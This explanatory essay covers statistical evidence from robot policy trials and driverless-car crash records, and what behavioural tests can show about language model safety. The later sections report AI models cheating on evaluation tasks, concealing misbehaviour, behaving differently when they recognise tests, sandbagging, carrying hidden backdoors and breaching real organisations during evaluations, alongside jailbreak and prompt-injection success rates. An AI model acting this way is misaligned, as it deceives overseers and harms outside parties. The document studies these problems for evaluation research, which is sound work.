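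Comparing two policies is even harder. Suppose the first succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and the second in 14 of 20. If the policies were equally good and 32 of the 40 trials succeeded in total, the first would lead by at least this much about 12% of the time.

These calculations assume that the conditions stay the same, which is hard to ensure with physical objects. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that folds shirts from several marked starting positions. It succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four of these positions. After the lab was reorganised, it failed in all eight trials from the same four positions. If nothing relevant had changed, chance would produce a split this extreme only about 0.2% of the time. If the researchers had not reused the same positions, they might have blamed the policy or a different choice of starting points.

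Their main recommendations are:

- Write down exactly what counts as success before testing. Three of the researchers once watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip over the cup, and they disagreed about whether it had succeeded.
- Match the starting positions between policies, for example by laying a photograph of the earlier scene over the live camera image.
- Alternate between the policies in one session, without telling the evaluator which one is running.
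- Have someone other than the person who trained the policy judge the trials.
- Report the number of trials, a statistical analysis and a description of the failures, as well as the success rate.

They also recommend recording partial success. One policy for serving pancakes completed the task in only 4 of 23 trials, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. Its problem was lifting the pancake afterwards. In another test, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials, but they failed in different ways and would need different fixes. In six of its seven failures, the first policy either did not grasp the bar or dropped it too early. The second always picked the bar up, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else.

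### Stopping early

Researchers want to stop when the result looks clear and run more trials when it does not. With an ordinary significance test, doing so increases the risk of a false positive. If someone tests normally distributed data at the 5% level ten times while the data come in, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

Snyder and colleagues developed STEP, a *sequential test* that allows a decision after every trial. The tester first chooses the maximum number of trials, N, and the acceptable probability α of wrongly declaring one policy better. STEP spreads this risk evenly, so the risk allowed so far grows by α/N with each trial. Before the first trial, it calculates which pairs of success counts would justify stopping after each trial without exceeding the allowed risk, even in the worst case where the two policies are equally good. If the counts never reach such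 a pair, the test ends without a decision.

| Comparison on real robots | Success rates | Trials per policy before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 |
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56% and 92% | 19 |
| Placing a carrot on a plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | No decision after 100 |

The success rates come from all the trials, 50 per policy in the first two comparisons and 100 in the third. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. That can matter a great deal when each trial takes several minutes, but small differences are hard to detect with any method. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 68% and 76% requires about 390 trials per policy. At five minutes per trial, testing both policies would take about 65 hours.

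### Does simulated success predict real success?

A simulator can run thousands of trials without supervision. Some simulators compute the physics of a scene, while others, called *world models*, are neural networks that predict the next camera images from the robot's actions. Both kinds are useful for testing only if their results carry over to real hardware.

Recent studies report strong agreement between simulated and real scores, usually measured as a correlation across several policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 over eight policies between its world model and RoboArena, a ranking based on real robots. The evaluation took about 100 hours in total on one high-end graphics processor. The world model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reached 0.983 over six policies, each with 90 matched sessions. However, it received each policy's full sequence of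 actions, so the policies did not have to react to the predicted images. Correlations were somewhat lower for physics simulators, at 0.91 on three tasks in *WorldComposer* (2026) and 0.84 in X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026).

A high correlation does not mean that the simulated success rate is right. If a simulator halved every policy's success rate, the correlation would be a perfect 1. *SimFoundry* (2026) gives success rates for three policies on two tasks that involved real robots:

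| Task | π0, real and simulated | π0.5, real and simulated | GR00T N1.6, real and simulated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking dishes | 100% and 34% | 100% and 64% | 40% and 0% | 0.883 |
| Storing a marker | 48% and 4% | 60% and 20% | 32% and 0% | 0.915 |

The simulator never reversed the order of two policies, but its figures implied that a policy with a perfect real-world record fails two times out of three. The correlation of 0.883 is also weak evidence because it comes from only three policies. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores have a correlation at least that high about 16% of the time.

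Policies are also easier to rank when they differ widely. Developers often need to know whether a small change has helped, and *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to translate better simulated scores into better real performance. Familiar test scenes can also mislead. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) drew its starting positions from the same distribution as the simulator's training data. *PolaRiS* (2025) instead tested policies in simulated scenes that were new to them and found strong correlations, but *SimFoundry* reports that most policies did poorly in the PolaRiS simulator on its own tasks. Scores can also drop within one simulator when conditions change, as when X Square Robot's best policy fell from 53.9% under familiar conditions to 34.3% under unfamiliar ones.

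A safer approach uses real trials to correct the simulator's estimate, as in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). Suppose a tester runs 50 real trials, repeats each in simulation from the same starting position, and adds thousands of further simulations. The estimate is the average score of the further simulations plus the average difference between the real and simulated scores in the 50 pairs. In the simplest version, the variance is about 2(1 − ρ) times that of the 50 real trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores within the pairs and both scores are assumed to vary equally. The estimate is therefore as precise as one from 250 real trials when ρ = 0.9, but less precise than one from the 50 real trials alone when ρ = 0.3. Because ρ is measured across individual trials, a correlation of 0.98 between the average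 real and simulated scores of different policies does not show that the method will help.

### 275 million miles

The statistic people most want about automated vehicles is how often the vehicles kill someone. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

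American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the exact form of the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle's rate is no higher takes this many miles without a death:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. More common events need far less driving:

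| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event needed for 95% confidence | Time for 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

Requiring a perfect record is unrealistic, because other drivers can hit even a faultless vehicle. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Showing that a vehicle is safer than human drivers takes far more driving. A vehicle whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95% confidence.

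Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that automated vehicles were safe before they went on sale. Their estimate of 12.5 years of driving assumed a small fleet, though, and companies have since collected far more miles by carrying passengers.

### Driverless crash records

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published the most detailed comparisons. One, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, through January 2025. The crash data come from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency, and the mileage comes from Waymo.

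Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag inflated, and crashes with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent. Waymo later reported about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury over 127 million driverless miles through September 2025, but that update had not gone through journal peer review.

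These percentages depend on the human benchmark. Kusano and colleagues matched the human data to Waymo's vehicle type, road type and operating areas, because a national average would include country roads and motorways. They also allowed for unreported crashes. Police never hear of about 32% of crashes with injuries, according to a federal estimate, so the correction multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or 1.47. An 80% reduction with this correction would be 71% without it. The correction is reasonable, since driverless companies have to report even minor crashes, but it is an estimate and matters most for light injuries.

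The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and inexperienced drivers. If driverless taxis replace a representative mix of ordinary driving, it is the right benchmark for judging their overall effect on road safety. A passenger who would otherwise ride with a sober professional driver needs a stricter benchmark.

Insurance claims provide a partly independent check because they do not depend on police reports. In a 2024 study with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in the same areas. Compared with only recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo took part in this study too.

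Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injuries than human drivers in the conditions where they have operated. They provide little evidence about the safety of other companies' vehicles. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a rival company, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

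The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 human rate, 127 million miles would involve about 1.4 deaths, and a driver with that rate would have a 25% chance of having none. Even no deaths over that distance would only show, with 95% confidence, that the death rate was below 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate.

Deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars are hard to compare fairly with deaths from human driving. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. Leaving out this death because Waymo was not at fault would favour Waymo, unless the benchmark also left out deaths where the human driver was not at fault. Including it and comparing Waymo's total with national deaths per mile would be unfair to Waymo, because a two-car crash that kills one person adds one death to the national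 total, but this method counts that death once for each car. The right benchmark is the number of vehicles involved in fatal crashes per mile driven on similar roads.

A large reduction in deaths seems likely, but the reduction in serious injuries does not establish it. Fatal crashes more often involve high speeds, and the peer-reviewed comparison does not cover motorways. A driverless car might also avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that causes fatal ones.

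### When the software changes

A fleet's software changes over the 275 million miles needed to test its death rate. Strictly speaking, each update creates a new system, and the miles driven by earlier versions prove nothing about it. Between January and September 2025, Waymo's cars drove about 2 million miles a week. If a fleet like this received new software every six weeks, each version would drive about 12 million miles. That is enough to detect a large change in the injury rate, but less than a twentieth of the distance needed to test the death rate.

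Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence about the new version, because most updates leave most of the system unchanged. They also provide evidence about sensors, brakes and road conditions. To check the new version, engineers can rerun recorded situations on it and use the comparative form of adaptive stress testing to search for cases in which only the new version fails. They can also release it to a few cars first and compare those cars' rates of minor crashes and sudden stops with those of the rest of the fleet.

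These checks justify carrying over some of the earlier record, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much. They are least informative about faults that appear once in a hundred million miles. A new fault of this kind may not appear in any replayed situation, and an update can put it in thousands of cars at once.

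## What behavioural tests can support in safety claims about language models

Proving that a language model meets a specification requires specifying in advance which replies count as failures. This is much harder than classifying a car crash, which is plainly a failure.

Local robustness makes sense for images because tiny changes to the pixels don't turn a dog into a cat. Text has no equally good measure of distance. Changing one word, from "take two tablets" to "take ten tablets", can make advice dangerous, while a complete rewording can leave the meaning unchanged. Acceptable outputs are also harder to define. A classifier picks one class from a fixed list, but a question can have thousands of acceptable answers, and whether an answer is harmful may depend on who is asking. Researchers have therefore not agreed on a counterpart to local robustness for open-ended text.

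Developers rely on *behavioural tests*, which evaluate a model only by its outputs. These include benchmarks with fixed questions, red teaming, and simulated tasks in which the model works as an *agent*, using tools such as a command line to reach a goal.

### How scoring changes an estimate

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit group that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how the testers scored such attempts:

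| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not show. Excluding such attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

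METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

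### When attack success rates are comparable

Red teams often report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions that together justify comparing such rates. *Conceptual coherence* means the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. *Measurement validity* means each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to.

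Many published comparisons fail to meet these conditions. One study reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an older attack, but it tried the new attack 392 times per request and the older one only once. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on this model, although with a different judge.

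Judges can also make equally safe models look different. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and w the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is then

ta + w(1 − a)

In an example from the paper, half of each model's replies are harmful, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. Yet the first model scores 46% and the second 60%, because the judge makes different errors on each. It catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second model, it catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. More prompts would not remove the difference in scores. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model.

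The requests in a safety test may not be harmful. One published set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, so a high score on it is weak evidence of safety.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results from the startup Gray Swan for attacks that hide malicious instructions in material a model reads. The attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against one Nvidia model, but only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against two versions of Gemini 4. Judge error is unlikely to explain the gap between Nvidia and Gemini. But a judge that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless outcomes would give a perfectly safe model a score of 2%, so the gap between the two Gemini models is very weak evidence that one is safer than the other.

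### Can models recognise tests?

A valid success rate still describes only the kind of conversation that was tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks assume a model's behaviour in tests reliably predicts its behaviour in use. This assumption fails if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. A thousand test conversations without a failure would then bound the failure rate only for conversations that look like tests, and adding a million more of the same kind would not extend that bound to other conversations.

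*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell tests from real use, and the term doesn't imply consciousness. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now tell the two apart more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench*, using 413 test conversations and 333 real ones. They asked 12 models several questions about where each conversation came from and combined the answers into a score. They calculated the probability that a random test conversation would score higher than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. These results show how well models can recognise tests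 when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

Evaluators can also count how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. A model can react to a test without mentioning it, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognises tests less often. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's evaluation awareness as significant and not always verbalised.

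Anthropic therefore also looks for evidence inside the network. It measures the share of audit conversations in which internal activations link the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a share of 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These percentages are not comparable with Apollo's, which count only written remarks. As cheema points out, they also don't show whether the choices made the model look safer or less safe than it is, or by how much.

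### How awareness changes the results

In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a form of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by hiding mistakes. The training lowered the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested, and could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

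peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simpler comparison on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%. This is a tentative result from one artificial task.

A later OpenAI study found the opposite effect. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how the study compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from a coding tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, yet they did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

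A model's inference about the purpose of the test seems to have affected its success more than whether it recognised that it was being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the test and the real situations matched only roughly.

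*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. Because findings differ, evaluators can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. They have to measure the effect for each model and test. The paper also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

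Deliberately hidden behaviour is even harder to detect. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant behaviour in a network so that no efficient test will find it.

Behavioural tests still provide some evidence about a model that recognises many tests but not all. Suppose a deceptive model recognises 90% of tests and misbehaves in 10% of the rest. Each test then has a 1% chance of exposing it, so by the rule of three, 300 independent tests would expose it with a probability of about 95%. But if all the tests share a feature that gives them away, they are not independent, and the model might recognise every one.

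METR treats GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour as somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, which suggests that the monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less often, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it makes a clean result hard to interpret unless evaluators know whether the developer trained the model against the same monitoring.

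### Tests that do damage

Realistic tests may be harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they can give a capable agent tools that work outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Testing a capable agent can itself cause harm, so testers need safeguards before they know how dangerous the agent is.

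### An inability argument under review

A safety case connects test results to the decision to deploy a system. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They did not try to prove that the model had no such goals. Instead, they argued that it was unable to cause severe harm by scheming:

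- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, a working knowledge of its own circumstances.
- In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show enough of these abilities.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they cite two accidents to dispute its requirement for stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both failures resulted from access to an important system and a lack of effective controls, with no stealth involved.

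The CrowdStrike example is strong evidence that severe harm does not require exceptional stealth. Knight Capital's loss is weaker evidence because it was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

Barrett and colleagues judge that the test results give moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the dangerous abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks those abilities in use. The tests for situational awareness covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the deployed model might have other tools or accumulated information. DeepMind also did not prove that the model was not deliberately underperforming (*sandbagging*).

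The reviewers also could not tell which people and systems the case covered, because "internal deployment" could mean deployment to a small research team or to a company with about 185,000 employees. DeepMind may have intended the case only as exploratory research, but the reviewers judged it by the standards for a real deployment decision. They also praised it as more explicit than most public justifications, which made many of their criticisms possible.

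A developer can also support a safety claim by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties. This comparison is useful evidence if the same tests suit both models. But if the assessment of Fable 5 missed something, the conclusion about Opus 5 may be wrong for the same reason.

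### Which claims behavioural evidence can support

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, asked whether outside evaluators could check the claims that laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks require. They rated 21 such instruments green, amber or red by comparing the model access each one assumes with the access evaluators normally get. Green means that current access is enough, amber that special arrangements could provide the missing access, and red that evaluators lack the necessary access at scale.

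Their table has 16 amber entries, three red ones, one that is partly green and one without a code, although the accompanying text mentions four red entries. The partly green entry is Singapore's AI Verify, which mainly asks for measurable properties such as robustness to specified inputs. California's SB-53, which is coded red, requires developers to report on catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu infer that a meaningful report would need evidence about hidden objectives, but others could read the law as requiring less. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts.

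Their distinction between kinds of claims is more useful than the colours:

| Claim | Is behavioural evidence enough? |
|---|---|
| Bias or robustness is within stated limits | Yes |
| The model has a certain capability | Yes |
| The model has no hidden objective | No |
| The model does not deceive | No |

One successful demonstration is enough to prove that a model has a capability. Behavioural tests can also provide evidence that a model has no hidden objective, but they can't prove it, because a model that hides an objective can behave the same way during tests as a model without one.

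Defenders of testing argue that aviation and medicine also accept statistical evidence instead of proof. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics or chemistry limits how aircraft and medical devices can fail, and that engineers know their failure modes comparatively well. Language models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which aircraft don't do. These differences support more caution about hidden objectives, but not about every claim that rests on tests.

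### The dispute over guaranteed safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems that could cause great harm need quantitative guarantees, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. Their approach combines a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model.

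The case starts from the premise that tests alone are not enough. This is convincing for hidden objectives and for extremely rare failures, which would take too many tests to rule out, but less convincing for moderate harms that occur often enough to measure.

The premise about modelling the world is much more controversial. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, while harm happens in a physical world that nobody can describe completely or measure precisely enough. For instance, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people would require a reliable model of its effects on the human body.

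Supporters of formal guarantees can reply that the world model may include uncertainty and only has to overestimate the danger. This works when a cautious model still permits useful actions. A robot arm in a fenced area can still do useful work if the model assumes the worst about friction. But if a chatbot advises millions of people, a model cautious enough to cover every possible reaction might forbid almost any advice.

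A further premise is that someone can specify harm. Dickson's objection applies here too, because a formula would have to capture the physical and social details that harm depends on. Supporters can avoid needing a complete definition by choosing a stricter rule that is easier to check, such as allowing a laboratory machine to make only substances on an approved list. But someone still has to establish that everything on the list is safe, and the rule doesn't help with open-ended tasks for which nobody can write such a list.

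The last premise is that a verifier can produce the proof. Current tools cannot verify networks anywhere near the size of leading language models, but the proposal doesn't always require them to. A language model could write a program or plan together with a proof, and a small, trusted checker could then examine both, so we would not need to trust the model. This seems the most promising part of the proposal, although even a valid proof would depend on the world model and the specification being correct.

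Writing down a formal model's assumptions lets other people dispute them, but it doesn't make the model accurate. If the model is inaccurate, people may trust a numerical guarantee more than they should.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

A middle position is to use tests for what they can measure, add evidence from inside the network, and limit what the system can do. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which evaluators reproduce three kinds of internal evidence for a specific claim. The first comes from *probes*, simple classifiers applied to a network's activations. The second comes from altering activations to see which parts of the network a behaviour depends on, and the third from comparing the network before and after safety training. They consider probes and smaller interventions feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but do not consider the full set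 of checks feasible yet for the largest models.

Probes can add useful information. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a million replies contain only 100 deceptive ones, and the probe would flag nearly all of them along with about 10,000 honest replies. A developer might also train a model to pass the probe without making it safer. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this risk and hope that several independent kinds of evidence would be harder to game.

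Developers can limit a model's deployment without knowing its objectives. They can withhold dangerous tools, require human approval for risky actions and release changes gradually. A gradual release would probably have reduced the damage from CrowdStrike's update, whatever the underlying fault. But limits can fail too, as they did in the evaluations that harmed outside organisations, so developers have to test them against agents that try to bypass them.

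These safeguards, like separately written programs, protect much less than expected if they tend to fail on the same cases. A model that recognises tests well may also evade monitors well, so evaluators need to test the safeguards together as well as separately.
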